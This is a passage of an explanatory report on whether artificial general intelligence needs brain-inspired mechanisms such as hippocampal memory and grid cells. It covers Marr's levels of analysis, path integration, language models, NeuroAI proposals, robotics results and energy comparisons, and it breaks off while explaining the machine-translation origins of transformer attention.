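# Does artificial general intelligence need brain-inspired mechanisms? Hippocampal memory, grid cells and the case against copying biology

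## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn, reason and use what it knows about as well as a person can, across all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether AGI will need mechanisms found in the brain. The main candidates are the memory system of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events, and the spatial code of grid cells, neurons that fire in a repeating pattern as an animal moves about. Some researchers expect AI progress to stall without these mechanisms. Others reply that engineers have made great progress with little help from biology and will continue to do so.

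### Four claims

Four different claims tend to run together in this debate, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that a brain mechanism is necessary for AGI. Park (2026), in *Position*, defends this for explicit memory, which holds facts and events a person can recall. Implicit memory, by contrast, shows only in skills and habits. Park argues that language models learn implicitly, and that long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and metacognition (keeping track of what one knows and does not know) cannot arise from implicit learning alone. The claim is so strong that a single generally intelligent system without explicit memory would refute it. Park does not hold to it throughout. In one appendix, Park calls the hippocampal system a necessary condition for higher cognition, but in another recommends its structure as "a promising pathway", which is much easier to defend.

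A weaker claim is that brain mechanisms are useful but replaceable. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue that it makes sense to look to the brain for ideas, because the space of possible designs is vast and the brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. But they treat biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement, because engineers care about what works. Their examples include DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. DQN stored some of its experiences and trained on them again later, a method called replay that its designers took from theories of how the hippocampus and the cortex share the work of learning. Replay helped DQN a great deal. Some other method might have helped as much, but testing that would require comparing replay with the best alternative,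 not just with training without it.

Another claim is that any good learner will develop the mechanism unaided. Image-recognition networks and monkeys' brains responded in similar ways to the same pictures, although nothing in the training required the networks to work like a brain, according to a report in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. If that held generally, a mechanism could be necessary for AGI and still not worth copying, because ordinary training would produce it. Grid cells are a harder case, because an MIT analysis of more than 11,000 networks trained on the grid cells' task found grid-like activity only under very specific constraints, according to a summary on Slashdot, *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*.

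The last claim is that the brain is irrelevant. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* comes closest to making it. Its main example is the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models, which displaced the more brain-like recurrent networks although it lacks their feedback connections and has no internal sense of time. But the essay also predicts that AI will keep borrowing insights from neuroscience. It argues that intelligence can come about in other ways, which is a weaker claim than saying that knowledge of the brain gives an engineer no advantage.

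### A name, an idea or a mechanism

"Brain-inspired" is a loose label, and a good deal of the disagreement over what AI owes to neuroscience comes from that looseness.

Engineers sometimes borrow only a name from neuroscience. Transformers have a component called attention, which computes how strongly each item in the input bears on every other item. According to the essay in The Transmitter, most cognitive neuroscientists would use the word differently, to mean favouring some information over the rest based on expectation or will.

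AI researchers sometimes borrow a general idea from the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that signals pass through layers of neurons that respond to more and more complex features. Convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, have the same arrangement, with early layers that detect edges and later ones that detect shapes such as ears or faces. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes this scheme as a simplified version of the biological one, and notes that backpropagation, the procedure that made deep networks trainable, did not come directly from neuroscience. A successful system can therefore combine a layout taken from the brain with a learning rule taken from mathematics, so its success is poor evidence for or against copying biology.

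The closest kind of borrowing, which this report calls biological mimicry, copies a specific mechanism because the brain has it. Park's proposal does this with a memory module in which only a few units are active for any one item, units active together strengthen their links, and part of a stored pattern is enough to recall the whole. Park takes all these features from the circuitry of the hippocampus. Their merits are a separate matter from the success of transformer attention, which has little in common with attention in psychology besides the name.

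### Three levels at which one can copy a brain

The standard way to clarify what "copying" means comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he illustrated this with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level, the highest, describes what a device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what we expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order in which goods reach the cashier should not matter, splitting them into two piles and paying for each should come to the same total, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, so the goal determines the operation regardless of how the machine works.

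The middle level is representation and algorithm, which cover how the register writes numbers and how it combines them. It might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine, or it might use binary. The choice of representation affects which tasks are easy. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals.

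The bottom level is the physical implementation, which can differ even when the procedure is the same. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure that a cash register's transistors carry out. Marr also describes a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays faultless noughts and crosses by the standard algorithm.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, leaving many options at each. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, an earlier paper by Marr and Poggio, distinguished four levels but also described them as nearly independent. Hardware can still affect which procedure is practical. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, because biological wiring takes few resources and can grow in three dimensions.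 A highly parallel procedure that suits neurons may therefore be poorly suited to a chip.

"Copy the brain" thus has at least three meanings. An engineer can copy the brain's physical parts, by simulating neurons in detail or building chips that resemble them. An engineer can also copy its procedures and representations and run them on ordinary hardware, or adopt only its goal and reach it another way. Hassabis and colleagues recommend learning from the upper two levels and treat the physical one as less relevant. Park also sees no need to reproduce the brain's physical architecture. Marr compared the mistake of starting at the physical level to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, which make sense only in the light of aerodynamics.

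Pillow (2024) objects that Marr unduly favoured the computational level over the other two. Someone who gives that level priority will readily conclude that neural detail is dispensable, but whether any particular detail is dispensable has to be established by experiment.

### The hippocampus and its neighbours

The hippocampus lies in the temporal lobe, one in each hemisphere. It is named after the seahorse, which the human hippocampus resembles. Most research on spatial memory has used rats, whose hippocampus is shaped more like a banana. The hippocampus has three layers of cells, compared with six in the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. Anatomists divide the hippocampus into regions called CA1, CA2 and CA3.

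Most signals reach the hippocampus through the entorhinal cortex, which Park describes as the gateway between it and the neocortex. The classic route runs from the entorhinal cortex to the dentate gyrus, a strip beside the hippocampus, then to CA3, then to CA1, and back out to the cortex. On the usual account, the dentate gyrus gives similar experiences distinct codes, CA3 binds the elements of an experience so that a part can later bring back the whole, and CA1 handles the output. According to *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates*, CA3 also receives input directly from the entorhinal cortex, as does CA1, from a different layer of entorhinal cells.

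Recordings in rats linked the hippocampus to space. Rats with hippocampal damage do badly in mazes, and the psychologist Edward Tolman had proposed that rats navigate using a cognitive map, an internal model of how places relate to one another. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, looked for such a map in single neurons. According to The Psychologist, they implanted microelectrodes in 23 rats and recorded while the animals moved freely. Some hippocampal cells fired only when the rat was in one part of its surroundings, and other cells fired in other parts. These are called place cells, and the area where a cell fires is its place field. A place cell typically fires there whichever way the rat is facing.

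More than thirty years later, May-Britt and Edvard Moser were tracing the connections into the hippocampus when they and their colleagues found grid cells. These cells, reported in 2005, are in the entorhinal cortex and fire at many locations instead of one. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) describes the locations as forming a hexagonal grid across the room. Each firing spot has six neighbours at equal distances, so lines between neighbouring spots tile the floor with equilateral triangles, which is why some authors call the same pattern triangular. O'Keefe and the two Mosers shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. By then, brain imaging and recordings from surgical patients had given evidence of both cell types in humans.

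Nothing on the floor of the room has that hexagonal layout. May-Britt Moser (2018) inferred in the Nobel lecture that the pattern must arise within the hippocampal-entorhinal circuit, since no particular sense could supply it. Landmarks, the shape of the enclosure and signals about the animal's own movement still affect where both kinds of cell fire.

Research on navigation in rats is relevant to general intelligence because there is evidence that the same brain circuit handles more than physical space. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe an experiment in which rats pressed a lever to start a tone of changing pitch and had to let go when it reached a target frequency. Cells that behaved like place cells or grid cells during navigation could also fire at one or several points along the range of frequencies.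 Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that circuits which evolved for navigation later came to serve memory, planning and reasoning about concepts, and this hypothesis makes grid cells interesting to people outside robotics.

### Path integration

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Suppose a person starts at a door, walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north. With the door at (0, 0), the person is now at

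(3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4).

The vector home is the same one with its signs reversed, (−3, −4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. The person can walk straight back, about 37 degrees west of due south, without having taken that diagonal before and without seeing the door.

An animal does not get its movements in compass terms, however. It has signals about how far it has gone forward and how much it has turned, so it needs a running estimate of its heading as well. If it travels a distance d while facing at an angle θ to the east, the update is

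new position = old position + (d cos θ, d sin θ).

Head direction cells, which fire according to the direction the animal's head is facing, could provide the angle. The method's weakness is that errors accumulate over a long journey unless the animal uses landmarks to correct them. If the walker in the example judges the northward leg to be 4.4 metres when it was 4, the computed way home ends 0.4 metres south of the door, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

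Path integration also shows that whether a system needs a brain mechanism depends heavily on which of Marr's levels is used to describe it. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) discusses a closely related case, a brainstem circuit that converts signals about how fast the eye is moving into signals about where it points. The circuit integrates, or sums velocity over time, because position is that sum; a circuit that multiplied or factorised would send the eye to the wrong place. Similarly, a rat or robot that has to work out its location from its own motion must in effect sum its movements. At the computational level, the "brain mechanism" is therefore close to unavoidable, and an engineer would arrive at it without studying the brain.

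The dispute is about the level below, how position is represented. A robot can store its position as two numbers, x and y, and update them by addition. The entorhinal cortex appears to use the periodic firing of many grid cells instead. It is an open empirical question whether that code does anything for a machine that a pair of coordinates cannot, and evidence that path integration is useful does not settle it.

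### What a language model is

Most claims about what AI lacks concern large language models. A large language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers train it on an enormous body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures the error in this prediction and is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that point is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8, it would be about 0.2. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it.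 The program repeats this process across the whole body of text. Developers usually add further training, for instance on human judgements of the model's answers or on problems whose solutions a program can check.

Pezzulo and colleagues stress how much this kind of training differs from an animal's upbringing. Somebody else selects the data, and the system learns language first and acts on the world later, if at all, whereas a child acts on the world long before it can talk about it.

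The transformer is a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one word after another and carried a running summary forward. A transformer instead uses attention to relate the items of its input directly to one another. Because it does not depend on reading in sequence, it needs a positional encoding, a signal that marks each item's place in the order.

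The context window is the amount of text or other input that the model can take into account at once. To write a reply, the model produces one token, the program appends it to the input, and the model produces the next token from the longer input. All the information the model can use during a conversation is therefore in either the window or the weights. Park compares the window to human working memory, the short-term store for what a person is currently thinking about.

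The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If a user mentions a new colleague's name, the model can use the name while it remains in the context window. In a new conversation the name is gone unless the surrounding software has saved it and puts it back into the window, a technique called retrieval. There are experimental exceptions, such as Titans, which has a memory component that keeps changing while the system runs.

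The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly thinks such a model already has, in a sense, something like a hippocampus. In Discover Magazine's *AI and the Human Brain*, he says transformers have gained some hippocampus-like functions, the storage and retrieval of detailed facts, without a separate organ for them. The whole system, in his description, resembles one big "pureed" hippocampus. Park finds no explicit memory in the same kind of system. They differ partly because O'Reilly is considering what the system can do, and a prompt does bring back stored detail. Park also asks how the system does it, and looks for sparse codes and for lasting storage after a single experience.

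### Which definition of AGI

The definition at the start of this section follows Park's, and the most important word in it is "learn". A system whose weights never change after training has to do all its later learning in the context window or through outside storage. If human-level learning means what a person does over a year in a new job, that looks like a serious restriction, and the case for some further memory mechanism is credible from the start.

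A rival definition doesn't mention learning. An essay in The Transmitter quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who saw the goal as building machines that can perform any task a human can do. On a plain reading, a model with fixed weights could meet that standard if its training had covered enough tasks, and the lack of a hippocampus would matter only if it caused the model to fail at some task. Someone who thinks AGI needs something like a hippocampus can reply that learning a new job over a year is itself a task humans do, which would make the two definitions nearly equivalent. That reply is fair, but the argument then has to rest on long tasks that models actually fail rather than on how models differ from brains.

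A looser definition of AGI would settle the dispute. Park mentions Microsoft researchers who saw GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an early and incomplete AGI, and an OpenAI researcher who said the company had reached AGI with o1, a later model that reasons at length before it answers. Park considers these minority views. If the second is right, AGI arrived without a purpose-built hippocampal memory, and at least Park's version of the necessity claim is already false.

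## The argument that the brain is the best guide to general intelligence

Hassabis and colleagues gave the best-known argument for studying the brain in 2017, when all four worked at the AI company DeepMind. Their argument is about where engineers should search, and it has three steps:

- The human brain is the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible.
- The space of possible designs is vast, and probably very few of them would work.
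- Studying the brain therefore narrows the search.

On this view, neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and give engineers a reason to persist with existing ones. If a method performs poorly in machines but turns out to be central to how the brain works, Hassabis and colleagues would expect further engineering work on it to be worthwhile.

### Testing the premises

An existence proof shows that there is at least one way to do something, not that there is only one. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, gives the example of carrier pigeons, which for centuries delivered small parcels from one point to another, something aeroplanes could not do. The pigeons showed that the job was possible, but engineers eventually did it with drones, without copying feathers.

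The existence proof shows that a brain in a body, after a long evolution and a childhood among other people, is sufficient for human intelligence. It doesn't show that the hippocampus, or any other part of this combination, is the one that matters.

The premise is also weaker than it was in 2017, when the brain was the only working example of almost everything people mean by general intelligence. Today even strong advocates of brain-inspired AI acknowledge that language models write and debug software and solve open problems in mathematics, so the brain is no longer the only working example of those abilities. It is still the only example of others, such as running a household, and the argument is strongest for those.

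The claim that almost no possible designs would work is harder to assess, because nobody has measured how many would. If one design in a million worked, random guessing would take about a million attempts on average, but only about a thousand if limited to brain-like designs of which one in a thousand worked. Engineers, however, keep changes that improve performance and drop the rest. This can succeed even when working designs are very rare, provided that half-working designs lead towards better ones. Which designs are best to try also depends on the hardware. Olin-Ammentorp suggests that today's language models won out partly because their training methods suited existing parallel processors.

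Studying the brain narrows the search only if researchers can tell which of the brain's features matter. Hassabis and colleagues leave out the physical level. They distinguish their approach from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits closely, and from neuromorphic computing, which builds chips that work more like neurons. This lets engineers use what silicon does well, but it assumes that nothing essential happens at the physical level, and not all later advocates of brain-inspired AI agree.

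### The embodied Turing test

Zador, Escola and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, turned the general argument into a research programme in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). They use "NeuroAI" to mean the field between neuroscience and AI. They concede that the greatest challenge is working out which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter for AI and which engineers can ignore.

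They propose an "embodied Turing test" as the goal. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, must behave just like the living one. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up to primates, using existing recordings of behaviour and neural activity as the standard.

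This reasoning comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He thought it works only because much older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. Zador and colleagues infer that most of the work of building human-level intelligence lies in matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals, and that the remaining step would be much smaller.

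AI has since developed in the opposite order. Models solved open mathematical problems before any machine could convincingly do what a squirrel does, so a machine evidently does not need an animal's bodily skills before it can reason abstractly. Even AI for robots often starts with language and adds vision and action later. Pezzulo and colleagues contrast this with the order in which children learn.

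A defender of Moravec can reply that language models got their knowledge of the physical world second-hand, from people with bodies who wrote about it. That is probably right, but it means text can substitute for a body, at least for a good deal of reasoning. The test is also an odd measure of intelligence. It requires behaviour indistinguishable from the animal's, so a machine that built much better dams than a beaver would fail.

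### Actions, parts and episodes

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific proposal based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and learns from its errors. Language models are trained in a similar way, by predicting the next token, but the paper argues that they lack three other components of the best current versions of the theory.

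One is action. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to other regions so that they can predict the resulting sensations. Recordings in mice show that upcoming movements affect activity in almost the whole neocortex. A language model, by contrast, can write that an avocado is soft without having pressed one. Rao and colleagues would give AI one set of networks to predict the world and a separate set to choose actions, and the system would compare its predictions with what happened. They expect this to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes confidently, because the system could reject predictions that violate basic physics. That seems plausible for claims about physical objects, but it would not obviously help with an invented court case, which violates no physical law.

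Another missing component is compositional structure, which means building complex things out of reusable parts. A trip to the grocery store includes walking to the door, driving and parking, and each of these steps can be reused in many other trips. Rao and colleagues propose organising a model's states and actions in layers, with the higher layers changing more slowly. They hope this will improve long-range planning, save energy and make the system easier to interpret.

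The remaining component is episodic memory, which the model can write to as well as read. The model would store surprising events there and train on recombined pieces of them during an offline "sleep" phase.

Rao and colleagues support the design with evidence from neuroscience and with smaller systems for vision and navigation. They have not shown that it beats the best ordinary language model. Many of the failures that motivate it, such as trouble with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, were found in models from 2025 or earlier. They also say that GPT-5's routing system, which sends each request to a suitable model, already works similarly to their proposed layers. If so, commercial developers may be arriving at parts of the design on their own.

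### The workshop's three gaps

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation convened about seventy researchers and programme managers to discuss NeuroAI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a first report on the workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) describe humans and animals as "proofs by existence" that having a body may be crucial to general intelligence, and hypothesise that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. They use the existence proof to support a stronger claim than Hassabis and colleagues did. All agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, but they also all have cells, a metabolism and a common ancestor, so they cannot show which of these shared features intelligence depends on.

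*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same workshop, makes a more testable case. It argues that larger models and more training data alone are unlikely to close three gaps: AI handles the physical world badly, learns in a limited and brittle way, and uses too much energy and data. The paper proposes principles from the brain for each gap, and results from 2025 and 2026 can be used to check how wide the gaps are.

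### Bodily skill

The workshop paper says that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. For physical skill, it proposes designing the body and its controller together, as evolution did. A fly's visual system suits the patterns of motion that its flight produces, and a human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. The paper also recommends learning through interaction, in which a system predicts the results of its own actions and corrects itself.

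Robots have improved quickly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its latest vision-language-action model, a type of network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). At two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line required. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the robot's pace, so we cannot compare the robot with a human worker. Laboratory results were more uneven. The success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox, but only to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

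General language models can control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The workshop's example about the dishes therefore still holds, at least in this simulation, though walking to the kitchen is no longer the difficulty.

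The gap is closing fast, largely without copying biology. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's overall ranking, ahead of every architecture designed for robots.

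Touch also seems less essential than the comparison with fingertips suggests. The designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. But he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the company Physical Intelligence did both with vision alone, after training on more demonstrations.

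The principle of learning from the results of one's actions has better support. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulation test in which general models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but lost at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In an ablation, researchers stopped telling the model how far its movements had deviated from what it intended. Its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 32 minutes to 58. Rao and colleagues admire the brain for comparing intended with actual movement, but here ordinary software made the comparison.

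These results matter less if AGI means human-level ability across cognitive tasks, because a system that cannot load a dishwasher may still qualify. Its lack of physical skill counts against it only if thinking depends on bodily experience. AI developed cognitive abilities before physical ones, which is evidence against that dependence.

### Brittle learning

The workshop paper's second criticism is that most AI systems stop learning when training ends and fail when conditions change. Its proposed remedies include several memory systems that learn at different speeds and chemical signals that regulate when and how much to learn. Whether these would let AI keep learning after training is a large question, but another remedy, layered control, is easier to check.

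In layered control, fast layers keep the body safe while slower layers learn and plan. One example is the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves. It acts within about 10 milliseconds, far too fast for the cortex to take part. When someone gets new glasses, the reflex is slightly wrong, and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, recalibrates it over hours or days. The corrected setting then moves to the faster circuit.

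Robotics gives this idea some support. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. The workshop paper recommends roughly this arrangement, with a slow planner above a fast controller. It is also an old engineering idea, and its benefit does not depend on either layer resembling brain tissue.

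The evidence on brittleness is mixed. All four general models in the test that 新智元 describes did worse when researchers degraded the camera image. But Artificial Analysis gave each model only five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then tested it in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. Models that managed tasks under those conditions were not just repeating a memorised routine. Their notes also let them use what they had learned in later sessions, although that is a clumsy substitute for learning while they work.

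### Data

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. Olin-Ammentorp puts the median rate of conversation at about 200 words a minute. A child who heard speech at that rate for twelve hours a day, without a pause, would hear

200 × 60 × 12 × 365 ≈ 53 million words a year,

or about 530 million in ten years. Real children hear much less. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, according to Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. At Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of two tokens to a word, that is 150 billion words, or more than 280 times this very generous ceiling for a ten-year-old. The workshop paper describes the training data of language models as effectively the entire internet.

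The gap is real, but it is a poor guide to what engineers should copy. A count of words leaves out what a child learns by seeing and handling things. Children also start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model usually starts from random weights, so its training has to provide some of what evolution gave the child as well as what the child learns. The workshop paper recommends giving networks a better starting point, much as genes do for brains. The model also learns far more than any ten-year-old knows, including law, chemistry and many languages. Innate structure, bodily experience and conversation with adults could each explain part of the child's advantage, and comparing word totals does not show how much each contributes.

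### Energy

The usual comparison is between the brain's 20 watts and the hundreds of watts that a single AI processor draws. Olin-Ammentorp objects that this ignores how much work each of them does. At 200 words a minute a person produces about 3.3 words a second, so the brain uses

20 joules per second ÷ 3.3 words per second ≈ 6 joules per word.

Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of twelve language models running on modern processors, and the models used clearly less energy. The brain also does other things while a person talks, such as seeing and keeping the body alive, but Olin-Ammentorp includes that energy, reasoning that a brain cannot switch those functions off.

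The models' advantage depends on serving many users at once. Loading a model's weights from memory takes a lot of energy, and a data centre can spread that cost over a batch of requests. If loading costs *k*, each request adds *m*, and the batch contains *b* requests, the energy per token is roughly

*m* + *k*/*b*.

With made-up values of 1 for *m* and 30 for *k*, a request takes 31 units on its own but only 2 in a batch of 30. A brain is efficient without batching. A robot's computer needs to be too, because it has to respond immediately to a single stream of events, so the brain may be a more useful guide for robots than for systems that can batch requests.

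The brain's lead in energy efficiency is clearest in training. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain running at 20 watts for 25 years uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours, less than a ten-thousandth as much. Olin-Ammentorp prefers to count the whole body, at about 100 watts, because all of it may take part in learning. On that basis, the model still uses about 2,300 times as much energy as a person. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while each person has to learn from scratch.

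The workshop paper proposes saving energy with sparse activity, in which only a few units are active at any moment, and with chips that store information where they process it. Much of this belongs to the physical level, which Hassabis and colleagues set aside. These changes may well make AI cheaper and determine who can afford to build it. But a system could have general intelligence and still use far more energy than a brain, so the energy gap is weak evidence that general intelligence needs anything from the brain.

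### Borrowing the brain's goals

Some researchers would copy the brain's learning goals more than its wiring. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, has argued that different parts of the brain learn to optimise different cost functions, which also change as a person develops. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a large part that learns, including the cortex, and a smaller part that supplies innate drives, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

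A reward function gives each outcome a number, and the learner adjusts itself to obtain a higher total. A cost function works the same way except that lower is better. A crude reward function for a toddler might be

reward = sweetness − 5 × pain + 2 × a parent's smile.

Given some way to measure the three quantities, an engineer could write this formula in a line of code and use it to train a transformer. The engineer would learn from the brain what to reward, but could choose any learning system to pursue it, because the formula doesn't refer to neurons or their connections. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which Marblestone co-authored, accordingly places the brain's loss functions at Marr's computational level.

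The workshop paper gives a reason to think such signals are important. A person corrected in public feels embarrassed and avoids the mistake next time, but a language model that apologises for an error has no comparable signal to learn from. However, developers can already train models on human approval or on problems with checkable answers, and these simpler rewards have led to substantial progress in AI.

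In practice, the brain's reward functions are hard to identify. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards from behaviour, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who walks past a cake may dislike it, may be on a diet, or may not have noticed it. Brain recordings could help rule out some explanations, so researchers may need to study circuits in detail even if engineers never copy them. Mineault and colleagues warn that researchers who commit strongly to only the computational or algorithmic level could miss crucial details.

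Mineault and colleagues are mainly interested in safety and in getting AI to do what people mean. A system could be generally intelligent while pursuing goals very different from a person's, so the argument for human-like rewards is mostly about which kind of AGI to build. Even for safety, they want to copy humans selectively, since people also wage war and favour those close to them.

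## Attention in brains and attention in transformers

Transformer attention is a good test of how much AI has drawn on the study of minds. Its name comes from psychology, but the operation is much closer to some models of memory, including a model of the hippocampus, than to attention as psychologists describe it.

### Selective attention in people

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources.

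Spatial cueing is a classic way to study selective attention, the favouring of some information over the rest. A participant stares at the middle of a screen, and a cue indicates where, off to the side, a striped patch will probably appear. The patch then flashes up, and the participant reports which way the stripes run. People do worse when the patch appears somewhere other than the cued place. Their eyes have not moved, so the difference must come from how the brain processes the image. In recordings, neurons that respond to the attended place typically fire 20–30% more.

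### The transformer operation

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define attention as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Each token enters the calculation as a vector, a list of numbers. The transformer multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful to this token. The transformer compares the key with other tokens' queries, and the value is the information the token passes on. The tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values respectively, one per row.

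QKᵀ takes the dot product of every query with every key, multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results. A high dot product means a good match.

The d under the square root is the number of entries in each key. Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products. If the entries are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the typical size of the dot product is √d, or 8 for the 64-entry keys that Vaswani and colleagues used. Dividing by √d keeps the scores at a moderate size.

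Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The transformer then averages the values in V using these weights.

Take the word "it" in "The dog dropped the bone because it was tired". Suppose that its scaled match scores are 2 for "dog", 1 for "bone" and 0 for "dropped", and ignore the other words. Then

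e² + e¹ + e⁰ ≈ 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11,

and dividing each term by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for "it" is

0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33).

"It" now carries information mostly from "dog". If the scores had been eight times larger, "dog" would have received more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights slow training, because small adjustments then barely change the result.

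Their transformer runs eight of these operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. A single head would average different kinds of relationship together. When the model generates text, it sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

The attention formula doesn't account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a positional encoding to each token's vector. The encoding consists of sines and cosines of the token's position in the sequence.

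### Similarities and differences

Both kinds of attention let the same input have different effects depending on what is currently relevant, and both involve competition. In a transformer, softmax weights add up to 1, so more weight for one token means less for the others. Lindsay describes a similar idea in neuroscience, in which attention acts on circuits in the visual cortex that divide each neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours.

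The biggest difference is capacity. People cannot process everything at once, so they need attention to select what to process. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) cites an experiment in which half the participants failed to notice a gorilla in plain view. A transformer has no such limit within its context window, and it computes a separate query and a full set of attention weights for every token in parallel. For 1,000 tokens, a head without a mask computes a million match scores, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. Attention is therefore one of the main uses of computation in a transformer.

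People also have voluntary control over attention. According to Lindsay, the prefrontal cortex selects targets that suit the person's goals and sends signals back to the sensory areas. A transformer has no separate controller and computes its attention weights from the tokens and learned matrices. A user can still change the attention weights by writing "summarise only the second paragraph". Such an instruction resembles the cue in a spatial cueing experiment, but the model processes it in the same way as the rest of its input.

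Finally, human attention changes from moment to moment. A distracting flash draws attention for roughly a tenth of a second, and people are slow to look back at a place they have just inspected. A transformer computes new attention weights for each token, and nothing happens between tokens. It has information about the order of tokens but not about how much time passes. The essay in The Transmitter describes asking ChatGPT to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, which it could not do without running a separate program.

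### Origins in machine translation

Transformer attention began as a solution to a problem in machine translation. In the early 2010s, a typical neural translation system used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a fixed-length vector, and another to produce the translation from that vector. Such systems translated long sentences badly.

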